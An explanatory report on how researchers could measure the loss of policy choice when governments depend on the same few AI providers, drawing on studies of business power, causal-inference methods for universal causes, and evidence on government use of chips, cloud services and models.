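# Measuring lost policy choice when every government relies on the same AI systems

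## How do researchers estimate how much choice governments have?

Governments have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) systems, mainly language models that read and write text, to prepare for decisions by gathering evidence, comparing options, and drafting briefings and bills. A handful of companies make the most capable of these systems. If most governments came to rely on the same few, the systems could narrow what governments are willing or able to do, and do so everywhere at about the same time. Governments might overlook an option because the systems seldom suggest it, or avoid one because officials fear that a provider would cut off their access if they pursued it.

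Whether anyone would notice a loss of policy choice depends on how people measure governments' freedom. Political scientists have worked on that problem since at least the 1950s, mostly by finding a place or period in which some constraint was weaker and asking what governments did there that they did not do elsewhere. Nobody appears to have published such a measurement for AI. The nearest evidence concerns an older constraint, the power of business over governments that need its investment and jobs, and it bears on AI only by analogy.

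### Options that disappear before anyone votes

A government's policy space is the set of policies it could adopt without a penalty it considers prohibitive. The width of the space is the number of policies in it. For example, if a finance ministry's officials are given a list of 100 ways to raise revenue and treat 60 as open, the width is 60.

The policies a government adopts are a poor guide to how many options its officials treat as open. Suppose officials in one country treat 80 of 100 options as open, officials in another treat only 30 as open, and both governments raise the sales tax by one percentage point. Their records would look the same. A longer record would help somewhat, since the first government has more options to choose from, but if its voters want the same things for decades, it may use only five of its 80 options.

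The options missing from the second country's list are hard to see because, in most cases, nobody voted them down. Officials work out how a company, a lender or an ally would respond to an option and decide not to propose it. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the "rule of anticipated reactions" in 1937, as Baldwin recounts in *The Faces of Power Revisited*.

*Business Power and Social Policy* (Hacker and Pierson, 2002) uses a simple example to show how misleading the visible record of a vote can be. In the example, policies run along a line from left to right, and one group prefers the left end while its rival prefers the right. The legislature considers only two bills, both near the right end, and passes the one further left. The left group has won the vote, but both bills were close to what its rival wanted. Researchers need to explain why the legislature never considered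 a bill from the rest of the line.

Greer's case study *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters* (1974) examines why Gary, Indiana, did nothing about the waste that U.S. Steel's mill poured into the Grand Calumet River. The company had built the city around the mill from 1906. Water pollution first became an issue in local politics in 1967, when Richard Hatcher promised a local ordinance in his campaign for mayor. He won, but the city did not pass one. Greer notes that Hatcher had no council majority in his first term and did not control the Board of Health for three years. His aides gave the matter a low priority, and few residents pressed for action, partly because the currents carried the waste towards Chicago's water supply and away from Gary's. Officials also knew little about the state of the river and had a "tacit fear" of a quarrel with U.S. Steel, which might leave and ruin the local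 economy. By 1971 Hatcher's platform offered an ordinance only "if it seems advisable", and he took no action after he won his council majority.

Greer's explanation could hold even if no bill was defeated and the company made no threat. But fear of U.S. Steel is one of five reasons, and evidence from Gary alone can't show what City Hall would have done without that fear. To estimate this counterfactual (what would have happened without the cause), researchers need a comparative baseline, a place or period with little or none of the cause.

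### Two steel cities

In 1963 the political scientist Nelson Polsby, a pluralist (pluralists held that many groups share power in American cities), objected to studying things that did not happen. Lukes quotes him in *Power* (1974). Polsby argued that for every event there are infinitely many non-events, so researchers need a way to decide which ones matter. They can count the outcomes that a good number of residents wanted and failed to get, but then an ordinary study of decisions has a fair chance of finding them. If researchers instead pick the non-events that seem important to an outsider, Polsby thought, they prejudice the result.

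In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson studied why some American cities made a political issue of dirty air much later than others. Lukes, a sociologist, took the study as his best example of how to do such research. Crenson compared Gary with neighbouring East Chicago, which had a similar population and equally bad air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. U.S. Steel dominated Gary, which also had a strong party organisation. East Chicago had several steel companies and, when it passed its ordinance, no strong party organisation. Clean air was therefore an open option in East Chicago for thirteen years before Gary took it up.

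According to Crenson, U.S. Steel got this result while doing almost nothing. For a long time, its reputation for power was enough to keep the issue from arising. When activists later did raise it, executives agreed that the pollution was terrible but took no position. One activist complained, "If only there had been a fight", since a fight might have accomplished something. Gary finally passed an ordinance, largely because state or federal authorities threatened to step in. The company influenced even that ordinance without taking any action on it.

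Comparing two cities that differ in two respects cannot establish which difference mattered, so Crenson also used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution tended not to become a prominent issue where industry had a reputation for power, and its chances were worse where industry stayed silent. Strong party organisations also held the issue back, because clean air provides few of the specific favours that party machines trade in. But where industry was thought powerful, a strong party improved the issue's chances because it could use the issue to bargain with industry.

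Lukes argued that every claim that A has power over B implies that B would otherwise have acted differently. Open conflict between A and B provides evidence for this, because everyone can see what B wanted. Without open conflict, the researcher has to find other grounds for believing that B would have acted differently, and identify how A prevented it. Lukes thought Crenson had done both, but admitted that Gary was an unusually easy case. Hardly anyone disputes that people prefer not to breathe poison, and Crenson could point to similar people who had acted, or acted more easily, where the company's kind of power was absent or weaker. For harder cases, Lukes suggested, among other things, watching what people do when the power over them weakens. Researchers could use this method if a government ever lost access to its AI systems.

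Lukes also raised a complication that arises when a constraint has several sources. If two actors each do enough, alone, to change B's behaviour, removing either one changes nothing, even though B would have acted differently if both were absent. A researcher who finds that governments free of one constraint behave the same as those under it may therefore be seeing the effect of a second constraint.

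The best-known pluralist objections were not replies to Crenson. Polsby wrote eight years before him, and Wolfinger's *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* appeared in 1971, the same year as Crenson's book. Wolfinger argued that nobody had done empirical research explicitly on "nondecisions" (then the term for the suppression of issues before they reach a vote) and that such research needs data "difficult to gather or wholly unobtainable". Lukes reports a sharper point of Wolfinger's. When people don't behave as a researcher predicted they would if left to themselves, the researcher can't tell whether someone exercised power over them or the prediction was wrong. One of Wolfinger's footnotes mentions a possible solution, Andrew McFarland's suggestion that comparison might identify the non-events in a particular place. Crenson did roughly this with his 51 cities.

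Baldwin, a defender of the pluralist Robert Dahl, criticizes Lukes's treatment of the Gary case. Lukes says that the citizens would have preferred clean air, assuming, in parentheses, that it would not mean losing jobs. For Baldwin this assumption "goes to the heart of the matter". Steelworkers may have accepted the smoke in exchange for keeping the mill. In his second edition, published in 2005, Lukes conceded that he had been wrong to treat people as having a single, unified interest.

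The objection is a bigger problem for Lukes than for the measurement of policy space. Lukes wanted to show that the company dominated people against their interests, and the trade-off complicates that argument. A claim about policy space requires only that the city faced a penalty it regarded as prohibitive, and losing the mill would be a good example. Baldwin does show that "prohibitive" is a vague term. Some Gary residents may have seen the loss of jobs as unthinkable and others as something they preferred to avoid, and comparing Gary with East Chicago does not distinguish the two views.

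A rival explanation for why similar places act at different times is that they inherited different institutions. Szymanski (2025), in *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio*, compares two states that were both heavily industrial, densely populated and worried about keeping a competitive economy. New Jersey built a robust system of air pollution control after the Second World War, while Ohio, a pioneer in earlier decades, fell behind. Szymanski looks for the cause in the institutions each state had inherited. If she is right, governments under similar economic pressure can still adopt very different policies, so the difference between two places' policies is not by itself a measure of the pressure on either.

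### Before and after the Depression

A researcher can also compare one country with its own past. The most instructive example draws on a theory from Charles Lindblom, who argued that business holds a privileged position in any market economy because firms decide where and how much to invest. If a policy threatens profits, firms invest less, people lose jobs, and voters blame the government. Firms don't need to lobby or conspire to have this effect, since it results from thousands of separate investment decisions. Lindblom therefore called the market a prison. Hacker and Pierson call this kind of influence structural power, and distinguish it from instrumental power, which firms exercise through lobbying, campaign money and friends in office.

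They applied the idea to American social policy, which was mostly left to the states until the 1930s. Capital moves between states much more easily than between countries, so state politicians feared that any costly reform would drive firms to neighbouring states. No state passed old-age, health or unemployment insurance before 1929, which fits this account. Six states had pension laws by that year, but the laws were so weak that only about 1,000 people nationwide drew a pension under them. Workers' compensation for accidents did spread quickly after 1910, but employers wanted it. In one survey of 25,000 firms, 95 per cent favoured it.

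Other patterns support the same reading. Fifteen states and the District of Columbia passed minimum wages for women, most of them weak, but in the industrial Midwest and Northeast only Massachusetts did, and it relied on publicity for enforcement. States were also willing to spend on things business liked. Between 1902 and 1927, state and local spending on schools and roads grew about ninefold, while the share of spending that went to public welfare fell from 3.3 to 1.9 per cent.

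The Great Depression moved the decision to Washington. Firms had far fewer places to go to escape a national law, and their threat to withhold investment had lost much of its force because private investment had already collapsed. In 1935, over the opposition of most employers, Congress passed the Social Security Act, which included compulsory old-age and unemployment insurance that no state had dared to adopt a few years earlier. Marion Folsom of Eastman Kodak, who served on an advisory council for the law, estimated that about five per cent of employers favoured anything along those lines.

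The move of policymaking to Washington was not the only change that could explain the contrast between the 1920s and 1935. The election of 1932 gave the Democrats a majority of 311 to 116 in the House, unions grew, and a mass movement demanded old-age pensions. Hacker and Pierson accept that the instrumental power of business fell along with its structural power, so the contrast reflects both declines. Differences among the states before 1929 are better evidence for structural power in particular, since industrial and isolated states shared the same decade and the same national parties. Even there, Hacker and Pierson grant that it is hard to make a conclusive case for indirect influence. They list what they would expect to see if fear of capital flight affected policy, and check each item.

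All of this depends on the researchers' claim that structural power is "a variable, not a constant". A threat to disinvest works only to the extent that politicians believe it, which depends on how easily the firm can leave. A company cannot move a mine or a steelworks. Structural power also varies with the level of government and the policy, since some reforms cost firms nothing. The researchers add that the threat works as a signal that can rule options out but cannot show a government which of the remaining ones to choose. In this report's terms, structural power affects the width of the space, and ordinary politics determines the choice within it.

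Their method works only if the structural power of business varies between states and over time. If business had held the same structural power over Ohio in 1925, Montana in 1925 and Washington in 1935, researchers could learn nothing about that power by comparing them. Paster (2015), in *Bringing Power Back In*, a review of research on business and the welfare state, blames this problem for the collapse of the debate in the 1970s. Early theorists treated the power of business as intrinsic to capitalism, always present without anyone having to act. Paster writes that such forces "are clearly difficult to research", and he thinks the debate ended because its participants had exhausted it, with the theoretical questions still open.

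But an assumption isn't more likely to be true because a method needs it. The sociologist William Domhoff, whom Paster cites as the main dissenter, denies that business lost power in the New Deal and claims that corporations have dominated every important economic and welfare issue before Congress since 1939. If he is right, Hacker and Pierson mistook a change in the form of corporate power for a change in its amount.

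### Elections in open economies

Lindblom compared the market to a prison. Hacker and Pierson report his critics' reply that governments still have a lot of choice, because market economies all depend on private investors yet differ enormously in taxes, welfare and regulation. The United States, for example, adopted compulsory social insurance later than most rich democracies and still has no family allowances of the kind common elsewhere.

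Comparing countries allows a more exact test. Policy should change when a left-wing government replaces a right-wing one, and the size of the change roughly indicates how much choice governments have. Suppose, with invented figures, that left-wing governments outspend right-wing ones on welfare by six per cent of national income in countries that capital cannot easily leave, and by four per cent in open economies. The two-point difference would be the estimated loss of choice from openness. If the gap were the same in both groups, openness would seem not to have reduced governments' choice.

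Such a test misses constraints that parties anticipate. Parties want to govern, so they consider how investors would react to their plans. If a left-wing party expects trouble in the bond market, it may write a more moderate manifesto and then carry it out in full. Policy then follows the election closely, even though the party dropped some options before the campaign began. Researchers who compare governments with their promises would not detect this loss at all, and those who compare left with right might attribute it to a change in what voters want.

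The findings are mixed and the effects modest. Duane Swank (1992), whose work Paster summarises, followed corporate taxes over time in 16 rich democracies. He found that low investment led governments to cut corporate taxes, as Lindblom would predict. The effect was small, though stronger during economic crises. Dennis Quinn and Robert Shapiro (1991), who studied only the United States, found that corporate tax cuts correlated with business money in elections but not with declines in investment. Paster also describes a continuing dispute about globalisation as a whole. Writers such as Susan Strange stressed how it constrains national governments, while sceptics such as Geoffrey Garrett doubted that the constraint was severe.

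Two Australian reforms suggest why the size of the effect is hard to estimate. In 1987 the government pushed through a new mining tax against massive resistance from the industry, and investment barely moved. In 2012 it tried again. Ministers did not believe the new tax would endanger investment, but a media campaign persuaded the public that it would cost jobs, and the government dropped the plan for fear of the voters. Stephen Bell and Andrew Hindmoor, whose study Paster also reports, conclude that the power of business depends on beliefs about that power. The same is true of policy space, since a penalty that officials merely expect rules out an option as firmly as a real one. Policy space can therefore shrink without any measurable change in trade, investment or the law, and it can widen again when a government acts despite a threat and the penalty never comes.

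Small effects are some reason to think that governments in open economies kept a good deal of room to choose. They are weaker evidence than they look, because each comparison assumes that the constraint was less severe somewhere or at some time. Crenson used East Chicago, where no single company dominated, and Hacker and Pierson used a decade in which firms could no longer play one state off against another. Swank compared years and countries where investment held up better with those where it held up worse, but all 16 of his democracies depended on private investors throughout. His estimate therefore covers how a slump in investment affects corporate taxes, and leaves out any effect that this dependence had on all 16 in good years and bad.

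## Why does a cause that reaches everyone at once vanish from comparisons?

All of Swank's democracies depended on investors, which illustrates a general problem that the philosopher John Stuart Mill described in *A System of Logic* (1843). Mill thought the surest way to learn what a cause does is to compare a case where it is present with an otherwise identical case without it. But some causes, which Mill called permanent causes, are always present, so nobody can produce a case without them.

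His main example is a pendulum. A nearby mountain slightly disturbs its swing, which anyone can measure by carrying the pendulum away and seeing what changes. But nobody can carry it away from the Earth. Every pendulum ever observed has swung in the presence of both the Earth and the Sun, so observation alone can't show which of the two makes it swing.

Mill proposed studying permanent causes through their variation. No one can remove all the heat from a body, but people can add heat, which makes it expand. No one can remove the Moon either, but its position changes, and the tides change with it. This method only works if the cause varies. Mill also warned that two things may vary together because a third causes both, and he advised settling the doubt by producing the variation oneself.

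The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) described the same difficulty in medicine in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, where he wrote that "the hardest cause to identify is the one that is universally present". If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, some people would get lung cancer and others wouldn't. Researchers who compared the two groups would find differences in inherited susceptibility but not in smoking, and would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Rose accepted that in one sense they would be right, since genes would then determine which smokers fell ill. But they would have missed why so many people did.

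Rose also gave a real example. Within Scotland, researchers found no relation between the softness of a town's water and its death rate from heart disease, because all of Scotland's water is soft. Across the whole United Kingdom, where water varies much more, they found a strong correlation (0.67 in size, where 1 is a perfect match) between soft water and higher death rates. The correlation doesn't prove that soft water harms anyone, and Rose called the effect only "possibly adverse", but a study confined to Scotland could not have raised the suspicion.

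Rose advised looking for differences between populations, or for changes within one population over time. The Scots, for example, could compare themselves with the English. If every government came to rely on AI to the same degree, there would be no second population, and governments could only be compared with their own past.

### Four countries and one equation

Researchers who follow many countries over several years often use an equation of this form:

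width = country effect + period effect + *b* × reliance + error

The country effect covers whatever stays the same about a country throughout the study, such as its constitution. The period effect covers whatever affects all countries equally in a given year, such as a worldwide recession. Reliance is the share of a government's analytic and drafting work that depends on outside AI systems, from 0 to 1. The researchers want to know *b*, the change in width when a government goes from no reliance to complete reliance. The error term covers everything else.

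The invented example below has four countries. Before AI, their officials treat 60, 50, 40 and 30 of 100 options as open. Each government then begins to rely on AI and loses 10 options regardless of its own level of reliance, plus a number equal to 20 times that level.

| Country | Width before | Reliance after | Common loss | Loss from own reliance | Width after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.8 | 10 | 16 | 34 |
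| B | 50 | 0.6 | 10 | 12 | 28 |
| C | 40 | 0.4 | 10 | 8 | 22 |
| D | 30 | 0.2 | 10 | 4 | 16 |

Researchers would see only the widths and the reliance, and would have to work out the two kinds of loss from them. Country A lost 26 options and country D lost 14, so A lost 12 more with 0.6 more reliance, or 20 options per full unit of reliance. Every other pair of countries gives the same answer. Comparing the changes in two groups this way is called difference-in-differences. The common loss of 10 disappears in the subtraction because it is the same for both countries.

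So the researchers would correctly estimate that *b* is −20. To work out how many options the average country had lost to AI, they might then multiply 20 by the average reliance, 0.5, and get 10. But the four countries lost 26, 22, 18 and 14 options, an average of 20. If AI caused the common loss too, the estimate of 10 is half the true figure.

If reliance instead rises to 0.5 in all four countries under the same rule, each loses 10 options in common with the others and 10 through its own reliance, so the widths fall to 40, 30, 20 and 10. The average loss is still 20. Country A still has 10 more options than B, as it did before AI, and every other gap is also unchanged. Researchers can't estimate *b* from this comparison because they would have to divide a difference in losses by a difference in reliance, and both differences are zero.

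Any value of *b* would then fit the data. The eight widths would be matched exactly if AI had no effect and other events closed 20 options everywhere, if AI closed all 20, or if AI opened 10 while other events closed 30. In practice, statistical software would drop reliance from the equation or fail to estimate its effect, and the whole loss would be counted as part of the period effect.

Real countries wouldn't all lose the same number of options, and the differences could lead researchers to the wrong cause, as in Rose's example of universal smoking. Suppose reliance is 0.5 everywhere, and countries with large civil services lose 10 options while those with small ones lose 30. A study would find that civil service size explains the whole difference. A government could use that finding by hiring, but nothing in the data would point to AI, and the 10 options lost even by the well-staffed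 countries would again go into the period effect.

### The missing intercept

On a graph of lost options against reliance, the four countries from the table lie on a straight line. The line rises by 20 for each full unit of reliance, and its intercept, the value at zero reliance, is 10. Comparing the countries gives the slope, but it doesn't explain why the intercept is 10 instead of 0.

Economists call this the missing intercept problem. *The Missing Intercept* (Wolf, 2019) describes it for government policies and other events that change how much households and firms spend. If the government sends cheques to some households, researchers can measure how much more those households spend than others. The extra spending may also change prices or create jobs, which affects people who received nothing. A study that compares households and includes a period effect can't detect these wider effects.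 The paper isn't about AI and applies to policy space only by analogy, but the arithmetic is the same.

The name is a little misleading, because in the example researchers can read the number 10 off the graph but can't tell what caused it. A worldwide recession might have closed 4 options in every country, and AI the other 6. The widths, the reliance figures and the slope would all be the same as before, but AI would have closed 16 options in the average country instead of 20. If the recession had closed all 10, the researchers' answer of 10 for AI would have been right.

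The part that comparisons miss is not always large. Wolf studied the cheques that the US government sent out in 2008 and concluded that their total effect on consumption was close to their direct effect on the households that received them, so the intercept was about zero. He inferred this from evidence on government purchases, which under certain conditions spread through the economy in the same way as private spending. To do the same for AI, researchers would need a better-understood event whose effects spread among governments as AI's do, and it isn't obvious what that would be. The common effect of AI on policy space might also be close to zero, but comparing countries would not provide evidence either way.

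A common cause can also distort the estimates that researchers do get. *Estimation with Aggregate Shocks* (Hahn, Kuersteiner and Mazzocco, 2018) starts with a model of households that divide their money between a safe asset and a risky one. Some of the risk is particular to each household, and some, like a market crash, reaches everyone at once. Researchers who study many households in a single year see only the first kind, because the second affected every household in the same way. They therefore underestimate the risk that the households faced, and conclude that people are more averse to risk than they are. Adding a period effect to the household model generally didn't fix this. In a simulation of a more complex economy, ignoring the common shocks made people look more than five times as averse to risk as they were.

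Similarly, officials in many countries might avoid a policy option because they all fear that the same AI provider would cut them off. A researcher who interviewed them in a single year would see their caution but no variation in the threat, and might conclude that they were cautious by nature.

Hahn and colleagues recommend combining comparisons of households with a long record of the whole economy, in which common shocks recur many times. This method suits recessions and market crashes, but the worldwide adoption of AI may happen only once.

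Adding more countries doesn't solve the problem either. In *When Does N Buy Precision?*, Ablay, Xu and Wang (2026) study how differently firms respond to an event that reaches all of them, such as a change in monetary policy, and apply their methods to Turkish firms. Each change happens once, however many firms the researchers follow. One of the two methods they compare becomes more precise as the number of firms grows, provided its model of how firms develop over time is correct, but the added precision applies to the difference between firms' responses. They note that designs with period effects don't identify the level of the response. A study of 190 governments would have the same limitation as a study of the four in the table.

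### When the last government adopts

Governments are unlikely to all adopt AI in the same month. If some start in 2024 and others in 2027, researchers can compare the early adopters with the late ones in the years between. Economists call this staggered adoption and often use it, for example when American states pass the same law in different years.

Callaway and Tsyawo (2023), in *Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends*, point out that once all units have adopted, no method that needs a comparison group can recover the effect in later years. Researchers usually drop those years from the data. Callaway and Tsyawo's own method allows countries to follow different trends, which the standard method does not, but it does so by using differences in the timing of adoption, so it also needs some governments to adopt later than others.

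Suppose that a government loses 5 options in each of its first four years with AI, and none after that. Four governments adopt AI, one at the start of each year from 2024 to 2027. At the end of 2026, the first has lost 15 options and the last has lost none, so the gap between them correctly measures the first government's loss. A year later, the first has lost 20 options and the last has lost 5, so the gap is still 15. By the end of 2030, all four have lost 20 options and the gaps are back to what they were in 2023, so someone who looked only at the gaps would conclude that the effect had worn off.

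Slow effects are the most likely to fall in the years that researchers drop. A ministry might take several years to lose the analysts who knew how to cost a wealth tax without AI, and by then every government may have adopted AI.

Callaway and Tsyawo also mention that researchers normally drop any unit already exposed to the cause when the data begin, because nobody observed it without that cause. A study that began measuring widths in 2026 would have to leave out every government already using AI. Researchers also have to assume that governments don't change their behaviour in advance. A government that gave up an option in 2025 because it expected to depend on an AI provider by 2027 would break that assumption and make the later effect look smaller than it was.

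### How one government's AI use reaches another

The example assumes a common loss of 10 options. For AI to have caused this loss, it must affect countries in some way that doesn't depend on how much they use it. The most plausible route is through other governments. Officials borrow ideas from abroad and read what foreign ministries and international organisations publish. If AI systems lead those bodies to leave out an option, officials who never use AI may not come across it. An official may also drop an option that no other country is trying, because it looks eccentric or hard to defend. Economists call such effects of one country on another spillovers.

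Comparative researchers call this difficulty Galton's problem. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a study that compared the customs of many peoples. Francis Galton, a statistician in the audience, asked how far the customs were independent, since some tribes might have taken theirs from a common source, making them "duplicates of the same original". If a hundred tribes copied a custom from one ancestor, they provide only one piece of evidence about why it arose.

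Braun and Gilardi (2006) report that political scientists had long known about the problem but until recently treated it as an annoyance. *Globalization as ‘Galton's Problem’ (2006)* argues that globalisation is itself a form of diffusion, and that most studies of its effect on domestic policy don't sufficiently consider the consequences of this. This also casts doubt on the comparisons of open and closed economies. If a country with a closed economy cuts its taxes because countries with open economies did, the difference between the two groups understates what globalisation changed.

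Galton worried that researchers would count the same evidence many times and become too confident. Spillovers from AI would cause that problem and would also change the baseline group. If governments that don't use AI lose options because of those that do, the comparison leaves out whatever both have lost.

In the example, the common loss could equal 20 times the average reliance of governments worldwide. At an average of 0.5 it is 10, as before. If half of the world's governments rely on AI completely and the other half don't use it, the average is still 0.5. Non-users lose the common 10 options, and users lose those 10 plus another 20 through their own reliance, for a total of 30. The gap between them is 20. If the non-users also adopted AI completely, the average would rise to 1 and every government would lose 40 options.

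In *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects*, Minton and Mulligan (2024) distinguish three quantities for markets that can be very different. In the example here, these are the gap between users and non-users (20), the loss to users when only some governments use AI (30) and the loss to each government when all of them do (40). They show that researchers who know the first two still can't work out the third unless they also know how the spillovers divide between users and non-users.

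A small trial would still miss part of the loss. If a single small country adopted AI, average reliance worldwide would barely change, and the other countries would lose almost nothing. The gap and the user's loss would both be 20, so the estimate would be correct for that country, but it would be half of what each government would lose if they all adopted.

Sometimes a comparison gets even the direction of an effect wrong. Minton and Mulligan use an industry in which some suppliers become more productive, and they suggest farming as a close real case. In an example with invented numbers, each farmer sells 10 tonnes of grain at $100 a tonne and earns $1,000. Half of the farmers get better seed and grow 12 tonnes, and the extra grain pushes the price down to $87. Farmers with the new seed now earn $1,044 and those with the old seed earn $870, so the new seed seems to raise earnings by $174.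 When everyone has it, the price falls to $75 and every farmer earns $900, which is $100 less than before the seed existed.

Governments could run into the same reversal. A government that uses AI to prepare for trade talks might win concessions that keep more of its policy options open. If its partners use AI too, that advantage may cancel out, while the other drawbacks of relying on the same systems remain. A study done when few governments had AI would find that AI widened policy space.

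The analogy with markets has limits. Minton and Mulligan assume that giving both groups the same treatment leaves the difference between them unchanged. The four-country example meets this assumption because its rule was written to, but a large country might resist a worldwide trend that a small one has to follow. Spillovers may also be stronger between neighbours or close allies than between distant countries, which would leave some trace in the data that researchers can use.

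### What "without AI" could mean

A claim that AI has taken away some of country A's options needs a counterfactual, and people who say "without AI" may have different worlds in mind. In the example, country A's loss depends on which of these worlds is the counterfactual.

The simplest baseline is a country's own past. Country A had 60 options before AI and has 34 now, so it lost 26. This comparison captures the effect common to all countries, but it also includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. If a recession closed 4 of those options, AI is responsible for only 22 of the 26.

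Country A could also give up AI while every other government keeps it (unilateral exit). If A is one of nearly 200 governments, its exit hardly changes average reliance, and the common loss stays at 10. A can regain at most 16 of the 26 options it lost, the ones lost through its own reliance, which would bring it to 50. It may regain fewer if the officials who used to do the work have retired.

Comparisons between countries estimate the effect of one country giving up AI alone. For A, the slope of 20 times its reliance of 0.8 gives 16 options, which is the right figure for a finance minister deciding whether to cancel a contract. But ten options would still be closed after the ministry stopped using AI, and officials might wrongly conclude that AI had nothing to do with those closures. Lukes's point about constraints with several sources applies here, since removing A's own reliance leaves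 every other country's in place.

Collective exit means that all governments give up AI together. This also removes the common loss, so country A regains up to 26 options, or 22 if a recession closed the other 4. Collective exit is the relevant counterfactual for whether governments as a whole have lost policy choice, and no government can produce it alone. It differs from a return to the past because the recession and other events since then would still have happened.

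The remaining possibility is that governments keep using AI as much as they do now, but rely on several systems that were built independently. The equation can't describe this case, because reliance measures how much of a government's work depends on AI, not which system it uses.

Suppose that four governments each overlook 20 of 100 options because of the AI they use. If all four use the same system, they overlook the same 20. If they use four systems that each leave out a given option with a probability of 0.2, independently of one another, the chance that all four leave it out is 0.2⁴, or about one in 600. Each government would treat about 80 options as open in either case, so a measure of width would give nearly the same result. But with independent systems, there would probably be no option that all four overlooked. A government whose system never suggested a land tax could still notice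 one in a neighbour's budget, which would probably reduce the common loss as well.

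## Do governments in fact rely on the same AI providers?

If a government's AI system leaves out an option such as a land tax, officials may still notice it in a neighbour's budget, unless the neighbour's AI system left it out too. The size of a worldwide loss therefore depends on whether governments buy AI from the same companies and how much of their work they do with it. Nobody seems to have measured either for governments in general. The evidence consists of contracts, a few public registers of government software, technology companies' sales offers, and estimates of how many ordinary people use AI.

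An AI system depends on several layers of suppliers. Specialised chips do the calculations. Cloud companies house the chips in data centres and rent out computing over the internet. A model runs on that computing, and officials use the model through a tool such as a chatbot or a drafting assistant. Two governments can share a supplier at one layer and have different suppliers at another.

The layers also affect policy space in different ways. A chip maker has no influence over which taxes appear in a briefing, but a government that fears losing its chips may avoid policies that would anger the supplier or the country where the supplier is based. Models and tools can create the same fear and also lead officials to overlook an option. So if every government bought the same chips but used different models, the danger they shared would be the threat of being cut off.

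### Chips and cloud computing

The American company Nvidia designs most of the high-performance chips used for AI. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists 25 countries, including Ecuador, Armenia and Vietnam, where Nvidia had led or supported an "AI factory" (a ready-made data centre for AI work) by June 2026. The count excludes governments that use Nvidia's chips through a large cloud company. Switching to a rival such as AMD or Intel would require rewriting a lot of code, and both are also American.

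US export controls on Nvidia chips caused long delays in Kazakhstan's purchase of its first supercomputer. This is evidence of a penalty the US government can impose, but it doesn't show that Kazakhstan or anyone else has dropped a policy to avoid one.

The United Kingdom is the best-documented case of dependence on cloud companies, but even there the main figure is uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (2026), a parliamentary committee estimates that the government spends about £1 billion a year on cloud services. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, said that Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft account for as much as 80 per cent of what the government buys, and that officials "don't know the exact level of dependence". The tax authority has a ten-year, £473 million contract with AWS to manage tax data, and the Ministry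 of Defence has a £400 million deal with Google Cloud.

Onwurah worries that the US government can order American providers to hand over data or withdraw their services. She pointed to recent White House decisions that stopped Anthropic and OpenAI from sharing tools with Britain. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department directive also took Anthropic's newest models off the market for 19 days, according to theCUBE Research's *Ecosystem Lock-Up*.

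Computer Weekly's *Data dive* examined 19 government departments and 10 local councils using public internet records, which show whose servers handle an organisation's email and web addresses. It found 2,823 connections, of which 31 per cent led to Microsoft (466), Google (264) and AWS (137). A further 67 per cent (1,894) led to infrastructure that the government runs itself or keeps locally. But 28 of the 29 bodies relied on at least some suppliers subject to US law.

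One set of figures measures money and the other measures connections, so they don't contradict each other. A government can run most of its own systems and still be unable to work normally if an American company stops handling its email. But neither set measures reliance as defined in the earlier equation. A tax authority could store every record with AWS and still have its own economists estimate the cost of each policy option on a spreadsheet.

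Some governments are moving away from US providers. In April 2026 France moved its national health data hub from Microsoft to Scaleway, a French provider, and the German state of Schleswig-Holstein has replaced Microsoft products with open-source software. The European alternatives are small, though. OVHcloud, a French provider, had revenue of about €1 billion in 2025, compared with $128 billion for AWS.

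### Buying independence

Many governments now pursue "AI sovereignty", which broadly means more control over the AI they depend on. In June 2026, the European Union published a package of measures to reduce its reliance on American technology companies. The research firm Gartner forecasts that worldwide spending on sovereign cloud services will rise by 35.6 per cent this year, according to CIO Dive.

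Much of that money goes back to American companies. Meinhardt and colleagues reviewed the main sovereignty offers of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI, and concluded that they often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on these companies. They describe three kinds of cloud arrangement:

- The American company runs the cloud but adds controls. Microsoft, for example, lets customers hold their own encryption keys, so that Microsoft can't read their data.
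- A local company runs the cloud with American technology. In France, S3NS does this with Google's technology and Bleu with Microsoft's.
- The system runs in a secure facility with no connection to the provider's global network. Governments use this mostly for defence and intelligence.

Encryption keys protect a government's secrets, but a provider can cut off service without reading any data. Microsoft and AWS have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, which Meinhardt and colleagues take as an admission that such an order could come. Disconnected systems offer the most protection because they can keep running after a cut-off, but Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about whether every system sold as disconnected really is.

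The OpenAI for Countries programme had 18 initiatives under way in June 2026, about half of them linked to Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. Partner countries can adapt OpenAI's models to local languages and needs, but can't inspect or retrain them. OpenAI has shelved its Stargate project in the UK.

The Stanford survey relies on public announcements, so it describes how companies designed their offers but can't show how much any government's dependence changed after it signed. The researchers also credit the offers with benefits, including keeping public records inside the country and giving some local developers their first access to advanced chips. The main risk for researchers measuring lost policy choice is misclassifying governments with a sovereign cloud as free of American providers. If those governments were used as the comparison group, that group would also show part of the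 effect being measured.

### Two sources of models

Governments have more choice of models than of chips. James Benford of the UK's Office for National Statistics told a conference that concentration was easier to see among cloud providers than in AI itself. Chinese companies are the main alternative to American ones, and some governments are also paying for national models.

The Chinese company DeepSeek offers a free chatbot and has released its model under an open licence, so anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and change it. The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate*, which summarises Microsoft's report on the second half of 2025, describes DeepSeek's gains in Africa and in countries under sanctions. Price is a likely reason for the gains in Africa, and the absence of American competitors is a likely reason in the sanctioned countries. These figures concern ordinary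 users, and a country whose students use DeepSeek may have ministries that use Microsoft's tools, or no AI.

Open models of this kind give officials less reason to fear a cut-off, because the developer can't take a model back once a ministry has downloaded it. But if the model's answers seldom mention land taxes, running it on the ministry's own computers won't change that.

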